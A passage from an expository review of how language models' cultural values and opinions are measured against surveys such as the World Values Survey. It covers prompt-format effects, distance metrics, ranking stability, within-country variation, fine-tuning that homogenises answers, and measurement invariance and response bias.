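| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

The figures are distances from the American answers. When Mistral gives its reasons first, its answers are either about as close to the Americans' as Western countries' answers are to one another, or much farther away than Germans' answers are from Iranians'. The difference depends only on how the program picked the words.

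Libovický recommends letting models reason before answering and drawing dozens of samples. His better argument for this is that people use chatbots this way. Sampling also brought every model's answers closer to the Americans', but making a model look more American doesn't make a method more accurate. Reasoning first moved EuroLLM's sampled answers farther from the Americans', so an evaluator can't assume it will affect every model the same way.

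Libovický then checked whether a model's answers correlate with one another as people's do. For example, someone who wants religion to have a bigger role in society is more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated such correlations for all pairs of questions, across people in the survey and across repeated runs of a model, and measured how far apart the two patterns were. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95. In the setting that matched American averages best, Mistral got the average opinions roughly right, but its correlations differed from the American pattern by 1.62 and were stronger than people's.

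### Choosing an option or writing freely

Kabir and colleagues also asked the survey questions without answer options, since few people ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. In one version they told the models to take a clear stance, and in another to express themselves freely. GPT-4o then matched each response to a survey option. The researchers checked 200 of these matches by hand and agreed with about 96% of them.

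They conclude that models align better with cultures when they aren't forced to choose an option. With English prompts, one of the two free formats scored highest in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. But two of the four formats were free, so chance alone would produce seven or eight such results. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 answering as an American, whose score rose from 47% with the original options to 78% when it had to take a stance in its own words.

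Their results for prompts in local languages are harder to use because, for all five models, three of the four Bengali figures are identical to the English figures for the neighbouring format, which looks like a copying error. There is good evidence that format changes the result, but much weaker evidence that free text is the more faithful format. Some free answers had no stance to code, and when models answered freely as Americans, 7% of the outputs fitted no option.

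An evaluator who gave GPT-4o the original list of options could report that it represents Bangladeshis well, while a colleague who reversed the list could report that it doesn't. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue that, across the field, apparent cultural alignment can come from arbitrary design choices. A cultural alignment score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence. Findings of a Western default aren't necessarily all accidents, though, because researchers have found one with different questions and prompts.

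### Which response effects people share

People's answers also depend on how a survey asks its questions. In studies by Schwarz and colleagues that Didenko's team cites, people who read a list of options favoured the early ones, and people who heard it favoured the late ones. Psychologists explain this by what readers and listeners have had time to think about, an explanation that doesn't obviously apply to a model. The direction of the effect varies among models too, with some favouring the first label and others the last option.

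The effects may be milder in people. Mackinnon and Wang found that the order of options makes little practical difference in self-report questionnaires. Survey researchers can also give different respondents different orders, so that the errors largely cancel in the country's average. Evaluators of models get this protection only if they also vary the order, because a model that always receives the same order repeats the same error, however many times they ask.

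Other problems with surveying people arise in almost the same form with models. A loaded translation skews a model's answers as it would a person's. Both people and models sometimes agree with a statement regardless of its content, though models do so far more often. Refusals look the same in the data but have different causes. A person may skip the question on national pride because it is private, whereas a model may decline because it isn't a citizen of any country.

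A person answering a survey remembers the earlier questions, but a model has access to them only if the evaluator keeps them in the same conversation. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté started a new conversation for every question, while Libovický put the whole questionnaire into one conversation because his correlations required it.

### Averaging over wordings

Johnson designed her World Values Benchmark to address two of these problems, the effect of question wording and models' bias toward particular answer words. She developed it during a year at Google Research and used it to test two sizes of PaLM.

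The evaluator starts with a WVS question and several paraphrases of it, such as how important, how unimportant, and how important or unimportant religion is in the respondent's life. For each paraphrase, the evaluator records the probability that the model assigns to each of a fixed set of answers, which Johnson calls anchors, without having the model write any text. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, averages them over the paraphrases, corrects for the model's tendency to favor some anchors regardless of the question, and compares the result with the distribution of people's answers in each country.

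Suppose the two anchors are "important" and "unimportant". For one paraphrase, the model assigns them probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, and the rest goes to other words. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. For a second paraphrase, the rescaled probabilities are 0.50 each, so the averages are 0.625 for "important" and 0.375 for "unimportant".

Now suppose the model prefers the word "important" anyway, and gives it 0.75 even after questions with no real content. A simple correction divides each average by this baseline:

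0.625 / 0.75 = 0.83 and 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.50.

After rescaling, "important" gets 0.36 and "unimportant" 0.64, which reverses the model's apparent view of religion. Johnson's correction is Bayesian and more elaborate than this, but any correction depends on an estimate of the baseline. If the model favours "important" because people mostly ask about things that matter to them, dividing by the baseline may remove part of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

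She compared three versions of the benchmark: single prompts, sets of paraphrases, and sets of paraphrases with the correction. Single prompts gave unstable results, and sets of paraphrases were more reliable. The model's answers about whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those of people in the Netherlands. This doesn't fit the idea of a uniformly Western default, although the question contains a negation that a model from 2022 may have handled badly.

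Averaging over paraphrases is better than relying on one sentence, but the result still depends on which paraphrases are chosen. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies rarely reveal for their commercial models. And probabilities don't always predict what a model would write. The preprint of Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study cites research in which the most likely first word conflicted with the written answer more than half the time for some models.

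### Whether the ranking of models survives

Didenko and colleagues accept that scores will change and ask whether the models' ranking stays the same. Their benchmark, GYROval, contains 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half of the scenarios pit obedience against emancipation, and the other half pit sacred against secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor the emancipative or secular side.

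The scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, such as family, work and science, with four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging someone else's behaviour. Twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from Russia, answered in English at temperature 0. Eleven of them also answered in Russian and at the temperature their developers recommend.

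To compare rankings, the researchers used Kendall's W. Suppose they rank n models under m conditions. They add up each model's ranks to get its total R, and add up the squared differences between these totals and their mean to get S. Without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

If three models rank 1, 2, 3 as advisors and 1, 3, 2 as agents, their totals are 2, 5 and 5. The mean is 4, S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and W = 72/96 = 0.75. Identical rankings give 1. Random rankings give 1/m on average, so 0.75 is less impressive with two conditions than with seven. A related figure, the average rank correlation between pairs of conditions, is easier to compare because it is around 0 for random rankings:

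average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

In the example it is 0.5.

| What changed | Conditions | Models | W, emancipative | W, secular | W by chance | Average correlation, emancipative | Average correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | 7 | 20 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
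| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All these values are well above chance. Temperature has little effect, and role has the largest. The figures for role and topic understate the models' stability, because each role and topic has its own scenarios and even perfectly stable models would score below 1. After allowing for this, the correlation between rankings across roles is 82% of the achievable maximum on the emancipative scale and 62% on the secular one.

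The rankings are stable mostly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales. In the middle, the Russian model T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale when its role changed, and gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the secular one. Whether this counts as stable depends partly on the standard. In a study of emotions and personality, Trhlik and colleagues found an average W of 0.66 for nine models across five contexts and concluded that the rankings were not stable. Didenko and colleagues found 0.69 across roles, with the two scales combined, and concluded that theirs were. Didenko and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their comparison with chance, and partly to Trhlik's models being so similar that tiny changes reordered them.

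The small effect of language also contradicts an earlier study by Didenko's group. That study asked single questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, and one model's answers often varied more across languages than different models' answers varied within the same language. The researchers attribute the difference to the newer study's richer scenarios, but they also changed the framework and the models, so the cause is unclear.

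Models' scores changed substantially with the role they were given. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 57% of the time when acting as agents and 80% of the time when judging other people. That gap of 22 percentage points is nearly as large as the 29 points between the highest and lowest models overall. Some models varied much less across roles than others. On the emancipative scale, DeepSeek v3.2 varied by 7 points and GigaChat 2 Max by 46.

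A stable ranking supports the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses emancipative options more often than GPT-5 on scenarios like these. It doesn't justify calling either model emancipative, because the share of emancipative choices depends on the mix of roles and topics. It also can't show which country a model resembles, because that requires the score itself to be accurate. If every model's score rose by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same but the nearest country might change. Didenko and colleagues don't place their models on the country map, and they have no human answers to the scenarios.

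A ranking can also be stable because models favour an option's position. GYROval used one prompt template and always showed the options in the same order. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a check of the wording could identify which option was which. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role, on every topic and at both temperatures, and its high rank would look like a consistent value. A pilot with swapped options found no substantial effect, but its surviving records don't give the number of scenarios, the models or the size of the effect. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test on some of the models with the options in both orders.

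## Countries as the standard of comparison

To compute a cultural alignment score, an evaluator compares a model's answers with the answers people in a country gave to the same questions. The evaluator uses a formula to calculate the distance between the two sets of answers on each question, then averages the distances. Many studies then subtract the average from 1, so that a higher score means a closer match. The usual formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model matches a country.

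### Three distances

Take a question with five options, numbered 1 to 5. Let pᵢ be the share of the model's answers that fall on option i, and qᵢ the share of the country's answers. The simplest measure is the mean difference,

|Σ i·pᵢ − Σ i·qᵢ|,

which is the gap between the two average answers. Comparisons that use Hofstede's formulas or the Inglehart–Welzel map also rely on averages.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the whole spread of answers. Let mᵢ be halfway between the two shares, (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. Then

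JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ),

where a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the model or from the country, and shows you only the answer. The divergence measures how much that answer tells you about where it came from. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. Evaluators often use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

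Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats the answers as piles of earth on the five options. It is the least work that would turn one set of piles into the other, counting the share moved times the number of steps. If Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares on option k or lower,

W = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|.

Suppose a model always answers 3, while half of a country's people answer 1 and the other half answer 5. Both averages are 3, so the mean difference is 0. An evaluator using this measure would report perfect alignment, even though nobody in the country gave the model's answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 2 out of a possible 4, because half of the model's answers have to move two steps down and the other half two steps up (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2).

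| Model's answers | Country's answers | Mean difference | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 | Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Spread evenly over 1 to 5 | Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| All 3 | All 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 1 | All 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so a model that is off by one step gets the same result as one that gives the opposite answer. Wasserstein distance handles both cases sensibly, but it assumes that all steps are equally large, and it makes no sense for options without an order, such as a list of national goals. In the second row, two of the three measures put a model that spreads its answers evenly much closer to the country than the model that always answers 3, even though an even spread contains no information about the country.

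### GlobalOpinionQA

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of one model from Anthropic, where they worked, with survey answers from different countries. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and the rest from international surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. For each question, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the options and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between these and the percentages of respondents in each country who chose each option. Each country's score was 1 minus the distance, averaged over the questions.

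The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. Asking how someone from a named country would respond did make its answers more similar to those of people in that country.

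This shift was sometimes a caricature. About 31% of both Russians and Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt asked about someone from Russia, so naming the country made the error on this option larger. The prompt may partly explain this, because it asked about one person and the researchers scored the answer against a whole population. But the model was also overconfident when the prompt named no country. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

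Newer models show a similar default on Hofstede's questionnaire, the VSM 2013. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave it to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Most were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. Seven of the eight moved towards a country when the prompt named it, although the models had trouble with Japan and China. Unlike GlobalOpinionQA's distances, these distances depend on the constants in Hofstede's formulas.

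### Matching one person at a time

A country's percentages don't show who gave which answer. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) therefore compared models with individual respondents. The researchers selected 303 people from the WVS in Egypt and 303 in the United States, and paired each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models answered 30 questions as each of these people, in English and in Arabic. The researchers asked each question in four wordings, drew five answers per wording and kept the most common one.

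They scored exact matches, and also gave partial credit on ordered scales:

soft score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1).

The study left out every question that the paired Egyptian and American had answered the same way, because those questions could not show whether a model distinguished the two countries.

On average, the models scored 47% for the Egyptians and 59% for the Americans. The gap fits the usual finding of a Western lean, but neither number is impressive. Suppose that a model ignores nationality and always gives a pair the same answer, somewhere between their two answers on the scale. Its scores for the two countries would add up to at least 100%. The four models' scores add up to 106%, so by this rough standard they could barely tell Egyptians from Americans. (A few of the questions may have had unordered options, for which this calculation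 doesn't hold.)

The results for language were mixed. Prompting in Arabic raised GPT-3.5's score for the Egyptians from 47% to 50% but lowered Llama 2's from 48% to 45%. The multilingual model mT0 matched the Americans better in Arabic than in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried an "anthropological" prompt, which instructed GPT-3.5 to consider the person's circumstances and how insiders and outsiders see a culture. This raised the score for Egyptians from 48% to 51%. But the prompt also made the model reason before answering, which Libovický found can change scores by itself, so the anthropological instructions may not have caused the increase.

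Averaged over both countries, the models matched educated and upper-class people better than others. A paired Egyptian and American can also disagree for reasons unrelated to their countries. Both facts raise the question of how much a person's country has to do with their values.

### How much of the variation lies within countries

Hofstede himself estimated that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variation in his respondents' answers. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) review the later dispute in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. McSweeney and Baskerville objected to equating nations with cultures. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz later argued, in 2011, that values vary much more within countries than between them. In 2014, Patricia Greenfield argued that this is to be expected because people adapt their values to local conditions, which differ within a country.

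Plamen Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov defended the use of nations as units of comparison in a 2021 paper, "On 'nationology'". The last three had helped to develop the Inglehart–Welzel map and two of Hofstede's dimensions. The paper compares national culture to a gravitational field, arguing that the nation pulls people's differing values towards a common centre more strongly than demographic groups within the country or religions that cross its borders do.

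The two sides disagree less about the numbers than it seems, because a country can have a clear and stable average that is almost useless for guessing what any one citizen thinks. Suppose nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variation, answers follow a bell curve, and one country's average is one standard deviation above the mean of all countries while another's is one below. A random person from the higher country would outscore a random person from the lower one only about 62% of the time. If nationality made no difference, the figure would be 50%. But if a survey had 1,200 respondents in each country, the gap between the two averages would be about ten times its sampling error.

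This supports Akaliyski's view that national averages are real, and Fischer and Schwartz's view that they describe individuals poorly. A national average is therefore a reasonable standard for evaluating a model that forecasts national averages, but a poor one for a model that advises individuals.

### Country against class, education and religion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. It found gaps between the models and the groups about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. But a study of a single country can't show whether class or education matters more than nationality.

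Wightman and colleagues could test this because they used the European Social Survey, which questioned 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They gave ten model configurations, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 questions on values and opinions. The models answered in English without being given an identity, 20 times per question, and the researchers took each model's most common answer. They then scored how close it was to every respondent's answer:

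score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

The formula divides by the number of options rather than the number of steps between them, so two people at opposite ends of a five-point scale would still score 0.2. The scores therefore cannot be compared with those for Egypt and the United States.

All the models leaned in similar directions. Swedes were closest to them and Bulgarians farthest, and the gap of 0.090 between their averages was the largest found. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the group with the lowest scores. People who felt most comfortable with their household income scored about 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable, and women scored 0.010 higher than men. More educated people were also closer to the models.

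Swedes probably don't score higher only because more of them are educated, well off or not religious. When the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had about the same mix of people, the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029.

They also tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics combined. Country and social characteristics together explained between 28% and 43%. So each adds information that the other lacks, but together they leave most of the variation unexplained.

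The importance of country also depended on the questions. With only the 21 items from Schwartz's questionnaire, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. The full set included questions on climate change, the European Union and gay rights, and answers to these may reflect a country's current politics and media more than its lasting values. An evaluator can therefore make nationality look more important by choosing topical questions.

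These percentages measure how close people's answers are to a model's, not how much people's values vary. If a model answers 3, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 get the same score. The measure also favors middle answers, because they are never far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to pick the middle option, and they had the two highest average scores, 0.745 and 0.708. The researchers found that people's preference for extreme answers did not explain most of the group differences. But the two models' high overall scores are weak evidence that their values match Europeans' values.

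### Closer to the average, less like the people

If safe answers score well, training a model to raise its score may teach it to give safe answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested this on six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, then had it answer 31 questions in the role of 80 other people from each country. The prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

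They measured alignment with the same soft score as the study of Egypt and the United States. To measure diversity, they compared a model's answers for people from different countries and subtracted the average similarity from 100. A model that answers identically for everyone scores 0, and the real respondents scored 37.9.

Fine-tuning raised the alignment of every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, and made the answers much more uniform.

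| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used per question before | Options used per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |

The real respondents used 3.61 options per question. After training, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave almost everyone the same answer to a question, whether the person was Nigerian, Russian or Uruguayan. In a second version, trained without the American and Australian respondents, Gemma's diversity fell to 0.5.

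This kind of scoring makes some loss of diversity unavoidable. A forecaster who knows only that a respondent is a married Jordanian woman of 40 does best by giving the most typical answer for such women, and typical answers vary less than real ones. So the human figure of 37.9 is not a fair target for a model that gives each person one answer. But the forecaster would still give different answers for Jordan and New Zealand, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly didn't.

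The fine-tuned models also didn't always choose the most common answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues think the models defaulted to an option with many people on either side. That can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the respondents chose "trust somewhat", so always giving that answer would have received a higher soft score.

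The study shows that a model's alignment score can rise while the model gets worse at telling countries apart. A developer who looked only at the score would miss this. The study covers only small models and one training method, so it doesn't show that all cultural training has this effect.

### Accurate about places, unreliable about time

Countries' values also change, but most evaluations compare a model with a single survey wave. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used four waves of the WVS, from about 1999 to 2023, to trace how 40 countries moved on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to state what share of a population would choose each answer to the ten questions. This tests how accurately the models describe countries' values, not which values they express by default.

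The models reproduced the current differences between countries fairly well. On this version of the map, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' answers were 0.15 units (Gemini) to 0.24 units (Qwen) from that country's most recent surveyed position. When the prompt named no country, they were 0.49 to 0.62 units away. The answers were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand, and four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

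The models did worse on change over time. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they captured between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of the distance. For four stable countries, they showed more movement than had occurred. Most countries had drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by applying that trend everywhere. The researchers therefore shuffled the periods in which each model placed its changes and checked whether the match with the survey got worse. It consistently did so only for Gemini, which is the only good evidence that a model's estimates reflected when countries had changed.

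Six countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, had turned back along their earlier path. Four models therefore had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. They made a sharp turn at the right time in seven cases, and only four of those turns also covered at least half the real distance.

Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' picture of a country lags behind its latest survey, by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini and 7.0 for Claude. They measured this by finding the survey wave closest to the model's answer. This method exaggerates the lag, because the closest wave can be older than the latest one but never newer, so even random errors look like a lag. The standard itself is also out of date, since the latest wave ran from 2017 to 2023. A model that exactly described what people think in 2026 would lose points for it.

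### Whether a model should match a population

On all of these measures, a smaller distance counts as better, which is right for some uses. For example, a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs it to reproduce their answers, including how much the respondents disagree and how their answers have changed.

Matching a country's distribution of answers, however, does not necessarily improve a model's everyday advice. Suppose a country is evenly split on whether to report a brother's tax fraud. If a model told a random half of its users to report him and the other half to keep quiet, the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the country's would be zero, but no user would have received better advice.

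The strongest argument for matching is fairness. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model which mostly reflects some populations will promote their worldview and make people's opinions more alike. The European results also suggest that, even within rich countries, such a model may favour the views of people who are already privileged. These are good reasons to measure whose views a model is close to, but they don't establish that it should be equally close to everyone's, and Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the ideal level of closeness.

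Anyone who wants a model's values to match a population's has to choose the population. A user in Cairo could count as an Egyptian, a Muslim, a student or a citizen of the world, and these groups give different answers. Even a world average requires choosing whether to weight people or countries equally. India and China make up about a third of the standard if people are weighted equally, but Malta counts as much as India if countries are.

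Matching a country's answers can also mean adopting a majority's view of a minority. The European survey asked whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same right to adopt children as straight couples. Most of the models either supported equal rights on such questions or declined to answer, which may be one reason why religious respondents scored lower. A developer could raise the score by making the model less supportive of equal rights in countries where the public is less supportive. The survey results can show how many people hold each view, but they can't settle the moral question of whether this change would respect a culture or wrong the people concerned.

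Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that survey statistics are the wrong target even for someone who wants a model to fit a culture. They care instead about what a group regards as its own. Portuguese people of every level of education love fado, a traditional style of song, so differences in survey answers between classes are irrelevant to whether a model understands it. Many Portuguese live in buildings of three to seven floors, but they don't think of this as part of their culture. This objection is convincing for knowledge and customs but less so for values, because people who love fado can still disagree about abortion, and a model's answers about abortion will be closer to some people's views than to others'.

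## Whether survey scales keep their meaning when a model answers

A gap between a model's score and a country's score is a difference in values only if the questions measure the same thing in both. Psychologists test this condition, measurement invariance, when they take a questionnaire from one population to another. They write a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = τ + λη + ε.

Here η is the latent variable, for example how individualistic the respondent is. The loading λ is the amount by which the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the average answer of respondents whose η is zero, and ε covers everything else that affects an answer, such as a misread word. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

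F(x | η, g) = F(x | η),

where F is the distribution of answers and g is the group. Two respondents with the same η should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, because some comparisons need less of it than others.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
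|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which latent variable | Whether the concept has the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences and relations within each group, such as how steeply individualism rises with income |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' averages |

Placing a model among countries on a cultural dimension means comparing averages, so it requires scalar invariance.

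Suppose an item asks how important personal time is, with 5 as the most important. Among people, the intercept τ is 3 and λ is 0.5. Country A has an average η of 0 and country B has an average η of 2, so their average answers are 3 and 4. Now suppose a model rates almost everything as important, which raises its intercept to 4. Its η is 0, the same as country A's, but it answers 4. A researcher who assumes the human intercept calculates (4 − 3)/0.5 = 2 and reports that the model is as individualistic as country B. Adding more items with the same shift would make the result look more certain but would not reduce the error.

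Comparing the model's answers to different prompts avoids part of the problem. If its answer is 4 without a country in the prompt and 4.5 with one, subtracting the first from the second cancels the intercept, as long as naming the country hasn't changed it. But the implied change in η still depends on the loading. The half-point rise means that η rose by 1 if the model has the human loading of 0.5, but by 5 if its loading is 0.1.

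### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Survey researchers disagree about whether the WVS indices pass this test even when people answer. Alemán and Woods found that the indices fail it across countries. Boris Sokolov found a similar result for Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which is built from questions about autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. Didenko and colleagues, who use this concept in their own benchmark, report that Sokolov found only the part on choice, which covers matters such as abortion, to be equivalent across countries.

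Welzel and his co-authors replied that non-invariance is "an overstated problem with misconceived causes". One of their arguments is that a country can fail the invariance test because the scale has fixed ends, even if its people understand the question exactly as everyone else does. If nearly everyone in the country says that abortion is never justifiable, the answers pile up at the bottom of the scale and vary too little to correlate strongly with answers to other items. Welzel's group also argued that the indices still relate to other facts about countries as theory predicts, which they consider the more important test.

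Bart Meuleman and his co-authors replied that factor models designed for ordered answers can handle answers that pile up at one end of the scale. They also objected that using a correlation with outside facts as evidence of comparability assumes what it is meant to establish. For instance, if people in rich countries were more likely to choose the top of the scale, an index could correlate with wealth even if values were the same everywhere. They showed that ignoring non-invariance can distort a study's conclusions.

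Welzel is right that a failed invariance test doesn't prove that people misunderstood the questions. But his argument only explains why the test fails. It doesn't show that the averages are comparable, and Meuleman has the better case there. Several other researchers agree with Welzel that strict invariance is too much to demand, and the dispute is unresolved. So when an evaluator measures a model's distance from a country on one of these indices, the country's own score may be off by an unknown amount.

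### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Many questionnaires contain reversed items to catch people who agree with everything. A scale for neuroticism might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone who answers according to the content will agree with one and disagree with the other.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such items to test 56 post-trained models, 46 of them open. The models answered a 300-item personality questionnaire and a set of scales and tasks on risk-taking, with no persona and at temperature 0. The researchers split each answer into a midpoint m, a trait θ and a response bias b:

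ordinary item: x = θ + b + ε

reversed item: x = (2m − θ) + b + ε.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint m is 3. A worrier with θ = 4 and no bias answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A respondent with no leaning (θ = 3) and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both. Differences in the trait therefore move answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. To see which had the larger effect, the researchers averaged each respondent's answers to each kind of item and correlated the two averages across respondents.

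| | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ordinary and reversed items, across five traits | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
| Share of the differences between respondents due to response bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

The two rows contain the same finding, because the researchers calculated the share from the correlation ρ as (1 + ρ)/2. For ρ = 0.61 this gives about 81%.

The percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias determines 81% of any one answer. They also depend on how much the models differ in the trait. The estimated traits clustered near the midpoint, so even a moderate bias could account for most of the remaining differences. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed at +0.55 or above without them. Difficulty with words like "not" doesn't explain the result, since the correlations barely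 changed when the researchers kept only the reversed items without such words.

The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones. They scored 0.23 on an index of bias averaged over several scales and tasks, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. Their correlations between ordinary and reversed items were still positive, though ten models are too few for a firm estimate.

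Response bias shifts the intercept in the formula for invariance, and each model has its own bias. Comparing two models is therefore no safer than comparing a model with a country, unless the scale cancels the bias.

An earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), found acquiescence, a general tendency to agree, in all the models it tested. It measured acquiescence as the gap between a respondent's score on ordinary items and their flipped score on reversed items, which is twice b in Meyer's formula. The gap was 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, 0.6 for GPT-4, and close to zero on average among a million people. GPT-4's gap was within the human range, but higher than that of 89% of people. Meyer and colleagues tested more models and found that some leaned towards disagreement, so acquiescence is too narrow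 a name for what they found. They also doubt that post-training explains these leanings, because training models to please their users should push them all towards agreement.

Neither study tested values, and the effect on value questionnaires depends on how they combine the answers. The MFQ-2 averages the raw ratings, so each moral foundation's score includes the whole bias. Schwartz's centring removes any bias that is the same for all items, and Hofstede's formulas do much the same because their weights sum to zero. Neither method corrects for a bias that varies between kinds of question, for example if a model inflates importance ratings but not reports of how often it feels nervous.

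### Looking for the same factors

The first level of invariance requires items to cluster in the same way across the populations compared. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which needs many respondents who differ from one another. When Sühr and colleagues gave models a personality questionnaire without assigning them an identity, the answers varied too little to analyse, even at higher temperatures.

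In one study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire covering five traits, as 100 fictional people. Human answers to it fall into five fairly clean groups. None of the models reproduced these groups, although GPT-4 came closest.

The researchers then fitted the expected structure to the answers and measured the fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), where 0.95 or higher counts as acceptable. The table shows averages across the five traits for models that saw each item in a new conversation.

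| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-scales per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

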